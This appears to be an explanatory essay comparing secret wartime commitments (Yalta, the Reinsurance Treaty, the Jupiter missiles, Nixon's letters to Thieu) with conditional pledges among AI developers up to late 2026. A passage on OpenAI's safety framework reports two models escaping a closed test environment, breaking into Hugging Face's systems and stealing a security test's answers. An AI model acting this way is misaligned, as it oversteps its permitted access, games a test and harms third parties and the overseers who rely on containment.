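# Secret promises that take effect on a trigger: the Yalta pledge and undisclosed obligations among AI developers

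## What was promised at Yalta, who knew, and how the promise was kept

Joseph Stalin, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill met at the Yalta Conference in Crimea from 4 to 11 February 1945 to discuss the last stage of the Second World War and the postwar order. On the final day they signed a secret agreement that the Soviet Union would enter the war against Japan "in two or three months" after Germany surrendered. Germany surrendered on 8 May, and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan on 8 August. The United States published the text of the agreement in February 1946.

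The pledge was a secret contingent commitment, a promise between identified parties to do a stated thing if a stated event occurs, with its existence or terms hidden from outsiders. Companies developing advanced artificial intelligence could make such promises to one another, and governments and the public would have reasons to want to know about them. Yalta is a useful precedent because many of the participants' own papers are now open.

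When the conference met, the United States and Britain were at war with both Germany and Japan, but the Soviet Union was fighting only Germany. It had signed a five-year Neutrality Pact with Japan in April 1941, and each country needed the other to stay out of its main war. American planners expected to have to invade Japan's home islands, and they wanted the Soviet army to pin down the Japanese forces in Manchuria, the Japanese-controlled region of north-eastern China.

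### The agreement, clause by clause

*Crimea (Yalta) Conference* (1945), in "The World and Japan" Database, reproduces the full text of the agreement, which is fewer than 400 words long. The first sentence contains the whole Soviet promise. The Soviet Union would enter the war on the Allied side two or three months after the trigger, which was that "Germany has surrendered and the war in Europe has terminated". This gave it a window rather than a fixed date, and the agreement did not specify a number of troops, a front or a minimum effort.

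The Soviet Union made its promise "on condition that" it received concessions, most of which Russia had held before losing a war to Japan in 1904–05.

| What the Soviet Union was to get | Position in February 1945 | Chinese consent required? |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation of the status quo in Outer Mongolia | A Soviet-aligned republic that China regarded as its own territory | Yes |
| Southern Sakhalin and the adjacent islands | Japanese since 1905 | No |
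| An international port at Dairen, with Soviet "preeminent interests" | Chinese territory under Japanese control | Yes |
| A lease of Port Arthur as a naval base | Chinese territory under Japanese control | Yes |
| Joint Soviet-Chinese operation of the two main Manchurian railways | Chinese territory under Japanese control | Yes |
| The Kuril Islands, between Japan and Kamchatka | Japanese | No |

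Three paragraphs followed the list. The first required the concurrence of Chiang Kai-shek, the head of China's Nationalist government, for the terms on Outer Mongolia, the ports and the railways. Roosevelt was to obtain it "on advice from Marshal Stalin". In the second, the three leaders agreed that the Soviet claims "shall be unquestionably fulfilled after Japan has been defeated". In the third, the Soviet Union said it was ready to conclude a treaty of alliance with Chiang's government. The first two paragraphs are hard to reconcile, because the leaders made some of the terms depend on the consent of Chiang, who was not at Yalta, then guaranteed all of them without providing for his refusal.

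*Racing the Enemy* (Hasegawa, 2005), a history of the end of the Pacific War, points out that Stalin chose the wording carefully. Russia had not lost the Kurils in the war of 1904–05, so he put them in a separate article, which said they would be "handed over" rather than "returned" or "restored" like the other territories. The Allies had publicly renounced territorial expansion, and this drafting made it harder for anyone to cite that later as a reason to take the islands back. W. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, disliked the phrase "preeminent interests" and questioned the guarantee. Roosevelt replied that the guarantee was "just language".

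### An oral promise becomes a written one

The Yalta agreement put in writing an understanding that was more than a year old. In December 1941, the day after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt asked the Soviet Union to join the war on Japan. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, had his ambassador decline, citing the war with Germany and the Neutrality Pact. Within two weeks, though, Stalin told the British foreign secretary that the Soviet Union would join eventually.

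Stalin gave the first firm assurance during a conference of foreign ministers in Moscow in October 1943, when he told Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, that the Soviet Union would help defeat Japan once the Allies had defeated Germany. *The Secretary of State to the President* (Hull, 1943), Hull's report to Roosevelt, attributes the message only to "the person highest in authority", mentions help "to defeat the enemy" without naming the enemy, and breaks off with a note that the rest follows in another code. Hull wrote in his memoirs that he had sent one half in the navy's code and the other in the army's.

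A month later, at Tehran, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to open a second front in Europe by May 1944. Stalin repeated his pledge to them in return, and added that he would name his "desiderata" in due course. No record survives of a conversation at Tehran about these demands, but Hasegawa thinks one probably took place, because in January 1944 Roosevelt described the main ones, including the Kurils, Dairen and the railways, to the Pacific War Council, a body of Allied representatives in Washington.

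By the autumn of 1944 both sides treated the Soviet promise to fight Japan as settled, but not its date. In September Stalin complained that the Allied plans for Japan took no account of Soviet forces. According to a record of his talk with Harriman, held by the University of Maryland, he recalled that the Russians had already agreed to take part after Germany's defeat. On 14 October Deane, the head of the American military mission, asked him how long after that defeat the Soviet Union would start fighting Japan. According to Deane's cable home, *The Commanding General, United States Military Mission in the Soviet Union (Deane)*, Stalin deferred his answer to a meeting the next night. In that round of talks he declined to fix a date, asked for two to three months' reserves of food and fuel, and remarked that the Russians "would have to know what they were fighting for". In December he showed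 Harriman on a map what the Soviet Union wanted, and the list he gave that day went into the agreement with small changes.

Roosevelt and Stalin discussed the terms at Yalta on 8 February, and according to Hasegawa, Roosevelt accepted them within fifteen minutes. Bohlen's American minutes, *Excerpts from Roosevelt-Stalin Meeting*, show Stalin arguing that without these gains he could not explain to the Soviet people why they were fighting Japan, a country "with which they had no great trouble". Stalin also wanted the conditions "set forth in writing".

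Molotov handed over a Soviet draft two days later. The American record of that day (Harriman (1945), in *Harriman Memorandum of Conversations*) shows that the draft already had the interval of two or three months, so the flexible date came from Stalin. The draft did not mention Chinese consent. Harriman added that requirement for the ports and railways, and took some time to make Molotov understand why. Stalin accepted it and asked that Chiang also consent to the status quo in Outer Mongolia. Stalin conceded on Dairen and on joint operation of the railways, but kept the lease of Port Arthur.

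### Who held the text, and who did not

The agreement on Japan was a separate paper from the conference's official protocol. The State Department's *Trilateral documents* records that the three foreign secretaries signed the protocol. Only the three leaders signed the agreement. Churchill had attended none of the talks that produced it and signed without telling his cabinet. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, carried the American copy to Washington and locked it in Roosevelt's personal safe. The American chiefs of staff had seen the document and raised no questions. According to Hasegawa, nobody in the State Department except Harriman knew that it existed, not even Secretary of State Edward Stettinius. That is slightly too strong, since Charles Bohlen, a State Department officer, took the minutes on 8 February, but certainly few people knew. Stalin did not tell even senior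 diplomats who dealt with Japan, and they went on writing memoranda that assumed the Soviet Union would stay neutral.

China's case was different, because the Chinese government had long expected and wanted the Soviet Union to fight Japan. In October 1943 the Chinese ambassador in Moscow told Hull that he had authority to offer Stalin "any kind of alliance" if Russia entered the war, according to a State Department record. A diary entry from the following month, apparently by the same ambassador (Academia Sinica's *Thursday, 11 November*), records Harriman saying at a social evening that he sincerely believed the Soviet Union would join the war. In 1945 the three leaders mainly hid from China what Stalin had been promised in return for entering the war, much of which would come at China's expense.

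Roosevelt said he had not told the Chinese because anything said to them "was known to the whole world in twenty-four hours". A leak could have brought a Japanese attack on the Soviet Far East before its defences were ready. Stalin agreed, and said Chiang could be told once twenty-five Soviet divisions had moved east. Two days later Roosevelt offered to send an army officer through Moscow to Chiang's capital with a letter of instructions for the American ambassador to China. Stalin was to tell Roosevelt when to do so. China's right to be consulted therefore depended on a Soviet troop movement whose timing only Stalin controlled.

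Roosevelt died on 12 April, and Harry Truman inherited the arrangement. Chiang officially received the terms in mid-June, four months after the signing. The State Department's *China* notes that his prime minister, T. V. Soong, opened negotiations in Moscow on 30 June. By then, the main concessions had been granted without Soong's involvement.

### From Germany's surrender to the Sino-Soviet treaty

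Germany's surrender took effect late on 8 May 1945, when it was already 9 May in Moscow. The promised window, two to three months after the surrender, therefore ran from the second week of July to the second week of August.

Soong and Stalin were still far apart when the window for Soviet entry opened. A telegram to Washington reported that on 12 July Stalin pressed Soong to settle before the coming Allied summit, because he wanted to fix the date of Soviet entry with Truman there (Harriman (1945), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Harriman) to the President*). Soong went home without an agreement. On 16 July American scientists tested the first atomic bomb, and the next day the summit opened at Potsdam, outside Berlin. Truman understood Stalin to say there that the Soviet Union would be in the war by 15 August, according to a short review by the peace campaigner Bruce Kent (Kent, in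 *Racing The Enemy*).

On 26 July the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration, which called on Japan to surrender. Stalin was at the conference but did not sign. The National Archives' *Soviet Japan and the termination of the Second World War* attributes this to the Neutrality Pact, which was still in force. Hasegawa argues instead that Truman did not ask him. On this account, Stalin had expected to be asked and had wanted to be, because a joint ultimatum would have given him grounds for breaking the pact. According to a summary of the argument from UC Santa Barbara, Hasegawa's university, Stalin responded by moving the attack forward ten days, to 11 August.

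The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The next day Stalin ordered Marshal Aleksandr Vasilevskii, his commander in the Far East, to attack at midnight at the start of 9 August, forty-eight hours earlier than planned. That night he met Soong, who had just returned to Moscow, and they clashed again over who would run Dairen. At five in the afternoon on 8 August Molotov read a declaration of war to the Japanese ambassador, who had come hoping for Soviet mediation. It declared war from 9 August but did not specify a time zone. Midnight in the Soviet Far East was about six in the evening in Moscow, so the ambassador had roughly an hour's warning. More than a million Soviet troops took part. The Moscow Times' *Historians Rethink Soviet Role in Japan Defeat* puts the dead at 84,000 Japanese and 12,000 Soviet soldiers in two weeks.

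At seven Molotov told the American and British ambassadors that his government had strictly kept its promise to enter the war three months after Germany's defeat. He was right about the date, but the precision for which people remember the Yalta pledge was partly an accident and owed a good deal to the bomb. By Hasegawa's dates, the attack was originally planned for about 21 August, nearly two weeks after the three months had run out, and even the revised date of 11 August was a couple of days late. None of the Allies would have quarrelled over two days, and probably not over two weeks.

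The Soviet Union attacked without a Chinese agreement. The Yalta text required Chiang's consent to the concessions on Mongolia, the ports and the railways, but not to Soviet entry into the war, so Stalin broke no clause by attacking first. The attack did change Soong's position, since Soviet armies had been in Manchuria for five days when China signed the treaty of alliance on 14 August. Harriman had been working for weeks to limit the Soviet claims on Dairen, but when he met Stalin on the evening of the attack, he did not protest about the missing agreement. Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between W. A. Harriman and Stalin* (1945) opens with Harriman saying he was gratified that the United States and the Soviet Union were allies again.

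### Why Stalin moved when he did

Historians have offered three reasons for the Soviet attack: the promise to the Allies, the territory, and the atomic bomb. Hasegawa gives the promise the least weight, arguing that Stalin was ready to fight Japan with or without an agreement. The Soviet government had ordered a railway for carrying troops to the Pacific in August 1943, and Stalin had picked Vasilevskii for the eastern command by the summer of 1944. Two of his diplomats advised him that he could get what he wanted from Japan by staying neutral, one of them "without firing a shot in the Far East". Stalin wanted much the same territory as they proposed but did not trust that neutrality would secure it. Even on Hasegawa's evidence, however, the agreement had some effect, since detailed planning of the offensive began only after Yalta.

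The case that Hiroshima set the date of the Soviet attack rests on the order of events. Stalin's appointment log shows a full day of meetings on 5 August and none on the 6th, when the news arrived. Hasegawa reads the gap as despair: Stalin thought Japan would surrender before he could enter the war. On the 7th the Japanese ambassador asked again for a meeting about mediation, which meant that Tokyo was still fighting, and Stalin then sent Vasilevskii the order to attack. This reading is an inference from a blank day in the log and the timing of a request. It fits what Stalin told Harriman on the evening of the 8th, that the Japanese were looking for a pretext to install a government that would surrender and that the bomb might give them one. If he believed that, waiting until the 11th risked entering after the war was over, with a much weaker claim to what he had been promised at Yalta.

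Richard Frank, an independent historian of the Pacific War, disputes much of Hasegawa's book but little of its account of Stalin. In *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa*, he writes that Stalin would never have risked ending the war before his armies could secure "the spoils promised at Yalta". But Frank rejects Hasegawa's claim that Truman was racing too. Hasegawa argues that Truman removed from the Potsdam Declaration an offer to let Japan keep its monarchy so that Japan would refuse, allowing him to use the bomb and end the war before the Soviets entered it. Frank replies that Leahy told the chiefs of staff on 17 July that the deletion was under consideration, four days before the first full report on the bomb's power reached Potsdam. The chiefs themselves recommended the deletion on the 18th, for reasons unrelated to the Soviet Union. Another critic, Sadao Asada, questioned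 whether there was a race at all, and Hasegawa responds to him in *TSUYOSHI HASEGAWA vs. SADAO ASADA*.

Frank's dates seriously weaken the claim about Truman. They weaken the claim about Stalin much less, because he could have believed he was racing the United States even if Washington was not racing him. Stalin most likely went to war for the territory and entered two days early because of Hiroshima. The agreement gave him written American and British approval for his gains and also set their limits. After Japan's surrender he took the Kurils, and he gave up a planned landing on Hokkaido, the northernmost of Japan's main islands, which the Yalta terms had not granted him.

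### How the text came out

Officials had by then in effect denied the agreement in public. In April 1945 Stettinius said that Yalta had produced no further secret agreements except military ones. Time magazine presumed that he had spoken with Roosevelt's knowledge and consent. If Hasegawa is right about who had seen the paper, Stettinius may have believed what he said.

His successor, James Byrnes, confirmed the deal on 29 January 1946. Byrnes had been at Yalta but left before the last day. According to a report of his statement (Papers Past's *BIG THREE SECRET*), he did not learn until a few days after Japan surrendered that the United States had agreed to support the Soviet claim to the Kurils. Time added that he had not yet seen a copy of the agreement and did not know where the American copy was. But Harriman had addressed his July telegram about Soong and the date of Soviet entry to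 the secretary of state as well as the president, and Byrnes had sent Harriman instructions on Dairen in early August. Byrnes plainly knew that Stalin would enter the war and what Stalin wanted from China, though he may still have been telling the truth about the Kurils.

Byrnes also said in January that he saw no reason to publish the agreement. The State Department published it two weeks later, on the first anniversary of the signing. A news report datelined Washington, 11 February (Papers Past's *SECRET BIG THREE AGREEMENT*), gives the terms, but a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand dates publication to the 12th, possibly because New Zealand is most of a day ahead of Washington.

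The American press was angrier about the concessions made in return for the military promise, and about the government's denials, than about the promise itself. The Pittsburgh Press' *Secret, sordid and stupid* (1946) called the deal "needless bribery" and charged that it broke both the Allies' declared principles on territory and the government's assurances that it had made no secret political agreements. Byrnes vowed that this was the last of the Yalta secrets. Time reported that twelve days later a New York Times correspondent in Rome was investigating another, an agreement to forcibly return people to their former countries.

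## What counts as a secret contingent commitment

The Yalta pledge had five parts: identified parties, a trigger, a promised act, a time for performance (carrying out the act after the trigger), and secrecy. An invented AI case has the same parts. Alder and Birch are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their chief executives sign a private letter promising that if either company's model copies itself out of a sealed test environment, both companies will stop training new models within thirty days.

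The parties must be identified so that someone can demand performance. Birch can complain if Alder continues training, but no one else can hold a company to a resolution it made only to itself.

The trigger is an event that may or may not happen, or at least has an uncertain date, when the parties make the promise. By February 1945 nobody at Yalta seriously doubted that Germany would lose, but the date was still unknown. Germany's surrender was also a public trigger, one that anyone can see has occurred. The escape of Alder's model would be a private trigger, because at first only Alder would see the test result and Birch would depend on Alder to report it.

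A party can promise to act or to refrain from acting. Refraining is much harder for an outsider to interpret, since a country that stays neutral because of a promise looks the same as one that stays neutral by choice.

The parties can set two time limits. The first is a deadline for acting once the trigger occurs, which at Yalta was two to three months. The second is how long the promise stays open if the trigger never occurs. The three leaders did not set the second limit, presumably because they expected Germany to surrender within months.

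### What the parties hide

Parties can hide four things: that a promise exists, what its terms are, which event is the trigger, and whether that event has occurred. In 1945 the Allied leaders hid the first three, but they could not have hidden the fourth, Germany's surrender. The public knew none of the three. The Chinese government expected the Soviet Union to fight Japan but was not told what the Allies had promised the Soviets in return. Japan's leaders knew that Germany had surrendered, but they were still seeking Soviet mediation in August, so they evidently did not realise that the surrender had triggered a Soviet promise to enter the war against them.

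When a trigger is private, a party can also hide from its own partner that the trigger has occurred. If Alder's model escaped and Alder didn't tell Birch, Birch would still believe that no obligation had fallen due.

### Four arrangements that look similar

A small change to the letter between Alder and Birch turns it into something else.

| Arrangement | Invented example | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
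| Public conditional pledge | Alder announces on its website that it will stop training if a model escapes a test | Anyone can read the promise and its condition |
| Sealed pledge | Alder and Birch announce that they have signed an agreement and give the text to a notary, who will open it in 2030 | Outsiders know that a promise exists and that its text is fixed |
| Private plan of one party | Alder's board decides to stop training if a model escapes, and tells nobody | Alder can change its mind without breaking its word to anyone |
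| Parallel conduct | Alder stops training after an alarming test, and Birch gets a similar result and stops too | Neither company promised anything |

The first two are easy to recognise because the parties announce them. The other two can look exactly like a secret commitment from outside, as when two companies stop training in the same month and neither explains why. An arrangement can also belong to more than one category. If Hasegawa is right that Stalin was ready to fight Japan with or without an agreement, then Stalin privately planned to enter the war before he promised in writing to do so. This overlap is a large part of why historians still disagree about how much the promise mattered.

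### The Reinsurance Treaty of 1887

Germany and Russia signed the Reinsurance Treaty on 18 June 1887. The text, in German History in Documents and Images' *Secret Reinsurance Treaty with Russia (June 18, 1887)*, has all five parts. In Article I each empire promised "benevolent neutrality" if the other was at war with a third great power. The promise did not cover wars that began with a German attack on France or a Russian attack on Austria-Hungary. The two governments limited the treaty to three years and promised in Article V to keep its contents and existence secret.

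A war between great powers is a public trigger, but the exceptions depended on who had attacked whom, which countries at war usually dispute. An additional protocol gave Russia even more control over the trigger, because Germany promised neutrality and diplomatic support if the Russian emperor judged it necessary to defend the entrance to the Black Sea.

Germany had a reason to hide the treaty, because since 1879 it had been allied with Austria-Hungary, Russia's rival in the Balkans. *The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith, 2025) offers a general explanation for such secrecy. States usually form alliances partly to deter enemies, and a secret alliance can't do that. But a public alliance also reveals to other governments whose side each member is on, and may show them that a supposed friend is an adversary. In the paper's formal model, states choose secrecy when alignments are uncertain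 enough. Yalta fits this well, since Japan still regarded the Soviet Union as neutral.

The Reinsurance Treaty cannot show whether such promises are kept, because neither empire went to war with another great power during its three years and the promise of neutrality never took effect. Russia offered to renew the treaty in 1890, but Bismarck's successors refused. According to the editors' introduction to Berchem's memorandum, *Terminating the Reinsurance Treaty with Russia (1890)*, German newspapers discovered the treaty in 1896, causing a scandal. The protocol stayed secret until the First World War.

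### The Treaty of London of 1915

Italy stayed neutral when the First World War began, and both sides sought its support. On 26 April 1915 it signed the Treaty of London with Britain, France and Russia. In Article 2, extracted in *Primary Documents*, Italy undertook to use "her entire resources" to wage war against all of those countries' enemies. In Article 16 the four governments agreed to keep the arrangement secret. The same day they promised one another not to make a separate peace. According to UK Parliament's *Declaration between Great Britain, France, Italy and Russia*, they also signed another declaration to keep that promise secret.

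Italy's promise to enter the war was secret but not contingent. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online and Austria-Forum's *The First World War* both give the deadline as one month after signing, so no event had to happen first. Italy declared war on Austria-Hungary on 23 May, three days before the deadline, according to HISTORY.com's *Italy declares war on Austria-Hungary*. But it did not declare war on Germany until August 1916, and blamed the delay on an unprepared army, according to an encyclopedia article, *Treaty of London (1915)*. Everyone could see which country Italy was fighting, but only people who knew the treaty's text could tell that it had done just part of what it had promised.

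Some of the promises Italy received in return were contingent. If Britain and France enlarged their African colonies at Germany's expense, Italy could claim compensation, and if Turkey's Asian territory was divided up, Italy would get a share. A single treaty can therefore contain both contingent and non-contingent promises, and the definition has to apply to each promise separately. The Allies did take over German colonies in Africa, but Italy received no colonial territory at the peace conference. It received the Trentino, Trieste, South Tyrol and Istria, but not Dalmatia, which the treaty had also assigned to it.

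The Russian newspaper Izvestia published the treaty in 1917. Other accounts date this to late in the year, after the Bolsheviks took power, which is much more likely than Austria-Forum's date of 28 February, when the tsar was still on the throne.

### The Jupiter missiles in Turkey, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey in return. On the evening of 27 October Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow that night, which the National Security Archive has published in translation, Kennedy said the president was ready to withdraw the Jupiters if the Soviet Union removed its missiles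 from Cuba. He said the withdrawal would take four or five months and that the president could say nothing about it in public, because an open trade would split NATO, the Western military alliance.

In this case secrecy was a condition of the promise. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, wrote in 1988 that Robert Kennedy had instructions to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet reference to the assurance "would simply make it null and void". This gave the Soviet government a strong reason to keep quiet, at least until the missiles were gone.

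The Soviet side still tried to get the promise in writing, and Dobrynin brought Kennedy a letter from Khrushchev that described it. Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, reported that Kennedy handed the letter back on 30 October. Kennedy confirmed the understanding but would not put it on paper, even confidentially, since "who knows where and when such letters can surface". He added that such a document could do irreparable harm to his political career.

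Kennedy's account of the same meeting is almost the reverse. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (National Security Archive, 1962), he wrote that he had told Dobrynin there could never be any deal on the Turkish bases, and that Dobrynin had agreed there was none. In his record of the first meeting, *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy likewise reported telling the ambassador that there could be "no quid pro quo", and someone crossed out by hand the sentence that mentioned four or five months.

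Dobrynin's version is more believable. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary had been "very explicit" that the missiles were part of the deal. Sorensen had edited this out before the diary appeared as a book. The American government's secret files therefore contained a false record of its promise.

The United States kept the promise, though a little late. Crews began dismantling the missiles in Turkey on 15 April 1963 and took down the last one on 24 April, almost six months after the first meeting. National Security Archive (2023) describes how officials disguised the reason by calling the change a modernisation, in which submarines armed with Polaris missiles would replace obsolete Jupiters. They also removed the Jupiters from Italy, although Kennedy and Dobrynin had not discussed those missiles, to make the withdrawal from Turkey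 less conspicuous. The Air Force leaders who ran the operation did not know about the deal. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, told the official in charge not to ask why he had been given the job.

### Nixon's assurances to Thieu, 1972 and 1973

In late 1972 the United States was close to an agreement with North Vietnam that would end American involvement in the Vietnam War. South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, objected that the draft did not require North Vietnamese troops to leave the South. President Richard Nixon tried to win him over with private letters, several of which are in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Vietnam* file. On 14 November he gave Thieu his "absolute assurance" that if North Vietnam broke the agreement, "it is my intention to take swift and severe retaliatory action". The next day the American ambassador delivered a letter from Nixon that was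 classified Secret, according to the Office of the Historian's *Paris Negotiations Collapse, October 24–December 13, 1972*.

The assurance had parties, a trigger, an act and a rough time for performing it. It also had weaknesses that Thieu could have spotted. Strictly speaking, Nixon was describing an intention. Later in the letter he wrote that the United States would react "very strongly and rapidly" to any violation, but he added that he would need public support to do so effectively. In his *Letter from Richard Nixon to Nguyen Van Thieu* of 5 January 1973 (Nixon, 1973), he wrote that he had nothing substantial to add to his earlier messages. The peace agreement followed later that month.

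How secret the promise was is debatable. TIME's *Seeking the Last Exit from Viet Nam* reports that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief negotiator, repeatedly said in public that "there are no secret understandings". In April 1975, after Senator Henry Jackson alleged that there had been one, the White House confirmed that the letters existed but insisted that in substance they matched Nixon's public statements. This claim has some merit, since Nixon had publicly threatened to respond to violations. But a public threat to North Vietnam left him free to do nothing, while his secret commitment to Thieu, made to secure Thieu's cooperation, gave Thieu a claim on him.

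The United States did not honour it. After Nixon hinted in March 1973 that American forces might return, Congress banned military operations in Southeast Asia from 15 August unless it authorised them first, as Vietnam War Commemoration's *Case-Church Amendment Deadline Halts All U.S. Bombing* recounts. Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Restrictions on U.S. Military Operations in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Somalia* explains that Congress cut off funds to stop Nixon from bombing if North Vietnam violated the ceasefire. Congress thus outlawed the promised act almost two years before the letters became public. Nixon resigned in 1974, and American forces did not retaliate when North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975. The White House press secretary said that Congress's limits had made any understanding "moot", and Thieu accused the United States of violating its pledge.

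The case also shows that the parties to a promise can be hard to identify, because a leader's promise may not bind the government or company they lead. Nixon made a promise to Thieu but could not bind Congress or his successor. Truman, by contrast, took over Roosevelt's side of the Yalta bargain and largely kept to it. Like Nixon, the chief executives of Alder and Birch could make a promise on their own, by signing a letter that their boards have never seen.

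### Only the secrets that came out

Historians can study these cases only because the secrets got out, so the evidence excludes any promise that stayed secret. Journalists found one treaty, and a revolutionary government published another. A confession and a cable from the Russian archives revealed the Jupiter understanding, and an American senator's source revealed the assurances to Thieu.

It is hard to say how common secret contingent commitments are. Kuo (2020), in *Secrecy among Friends*, finds that more than 80 percent of alliance ties between 1870 and 1916 were partly or wholly secret, and that secret pacts were rare at other times. Bils and Smith also describe secret alliances as the norm before the First World War and almost non-existent by the Cold War. They suggest that the world's division into two blocs left less doubt about who was on whose side, and that nuclear weapons made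 public alliances better deterrents. That is plausible for formal alliances, but a count of alliances would miss the Jupiter understanding and the assurances to Thieu, since neither was an alliance.

The known cases also make secrets look shorter-lived than they are, because they exclude secrets that are still being kept. The Yalta text became public after one year, the Treaty of London and Nixon's letters after about two and a half, the Reinsurance Treaty after nine, and the Jupiter deal, if Sorensen's admission marks the date, after twenty-six.

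The gap's effect on estimates of how often parties keep their word is less clear. A disappointed party has a reason to speak up, as Thieu did, so broken promises would come to light more often than kept ones. But complaining also means admitting to one's own part in the deal, and an oral promise that both sides quietly drop may leave no trace. If Dobrynin's cables had not survived and Sorensen had said nothing, historians would have two memoranda in which Robert Kennedy refused any deal, and a sensible official explanation for scrapping old missiles. Many would probably have classed the withdrawal as one party's private plan. Company promises would be even harder to study, because companies have no general duty to open their files to historians after a fixed period.

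### The argument from Yalta

Someone who takes Yalta as a precedent for AI could argue as follows. The Soviet promise stayed hidden and still worked because five things were true of it. If they can also be true of a promise between AI developers, then developers could make and keep such promises without outsiders knowing. The five premises are:

1. The trigger was visible to all. Germany's surrender was world news, so no party could pretend that it had not happened or claim that it had happened early.
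2. Each party gained by performing. The Soviet Union stood to gain territory, and the United States and Britain to gain an ally against Japan. A promise of this sort is self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping it even though no court or outsider will punish a breach.
3. Secrecy did not weaken the promise. Stalin had made no public pledge that would have embarrassed him if he had stayed out of the war, and he attacked anyway. Theorists of international relations have often dismissed private assurances as cheap talk, words that cost nothing and so prove nothing. Yarhi-Milo, in *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors*, argues that a leader can sometimes convince an enemy with them all the same.
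4. Few people knew, and they kept silent. The secret lasted until well after the Soviet Union had entered the war.
5. Performance was unmistakable. After so large an attack, neither the Allies nor Japan could doubt that the Soviet Union had gone to war.

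## What AI developers have promised conditionally, in public and in private

As of early December 2026, no one has documented a secret agreement between AI developers to slow down or stop when a stated event occurs. But developers have made many conditional promises in public, and some have signed confidential contracts that contain triggers. In the summer of 2026, three developers also cooperated privately for weeks before outsiders heard about it.

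### Pledges that anyone can read

The table lists the main public conditional pledges. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

| Pledge | Trigger | Promised act | Who can see the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first | Stop competing with that project and start assisting it | The rival, and OpenAI if the rival shares its results |
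| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | Anthropic can build stronger models than it can make safe by its own standards | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic |
| Seoul commitments by sixteen companies, 2024 | A company cannot keep a model's risks below the limits it has set | Do not develop or deploy the model | That company |
| OpenAI's safety framework | A model reaches "critical" risk | Pause development until better controls exist | OpenAI |
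| Anthropic's revised policy, February 2026 | Anthropic leads the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe significant | Delay development | Anthropic, though others can estimate who leads |
| Anthropic Institute, 2026 | Other developers verifiably slow or pause | Slow or pause too (an expectation) | Anyone, if the verification works |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI can "make confident safety decisions" | End the delay to its stock market listing | OpenAI |
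| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic comes to believe that AI cannot be built safely | Stop | Anthropic |

For most of these pledges, the company that made the promise also decides whether the trigger has occurred.

The Charter clause is the oldest of these promises and the most generous to a rival. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger and said it would work out the details in case-by-case agreements. Those agreements would have been conditional promises between specific developers, and OpenAI did not commit to publishing them. The clause itself names no partner, so no rival could demand that OpenAI keep it. OpenAI has competed for years with companies that call themselves safety-conscious but has never announced that a project met the condition, and the clause is now mainly of historical interest.

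Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy linked each level of model capability to a set of safeguards, and the company promised to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply". In February 2026 it dropped that promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and keeps only a narrower promise to delay. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors went ahead. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

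Anthropic could change its policy alone because it had made the promise to the public. If it had made the same promise to OpenAI in a private letter, it would have needed OpenAI's consent to change it without breaking its word. Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments together at a summit in May 2024, but each company sets its own limits and judges its own models. In practice, the commitments are sixteen separate promises, and they are no harder to abandon than Anthropic's policy.

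OpenAI's promise to pause at "critical" risk has come closest to a real test. In July 2026 the company disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a security test. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts believed the incident may have crossed the "critical" threshold. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did.

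OpenAI did say that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" one of the two models, an unreleased prototype. From outside, this could be the promised pause, part of it, or an ordinary response to an accident. The event would probably have become public anyway, because Hugging Face had detected the break-in days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, but only OpenAI could say whether the event counted as the trigger.

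The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's group for studying AI's effects on society, has described an arrangement closer to Yalta, where each side's promise depended on the other's. It stated in 2026 that it expects Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers verifiably did so. This is a prediction, which, like Nixon's statement of intent to Thieu, is weaker than a promise. The condition also requires a means of verification that developers said they did not have. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies, including Amodei, signed a statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools. Nolan reports that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

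### The statements of 12 September 2026

On one Saturday in September, the leaders of four rival AI developers endorsed slower progress. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), quoted it and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

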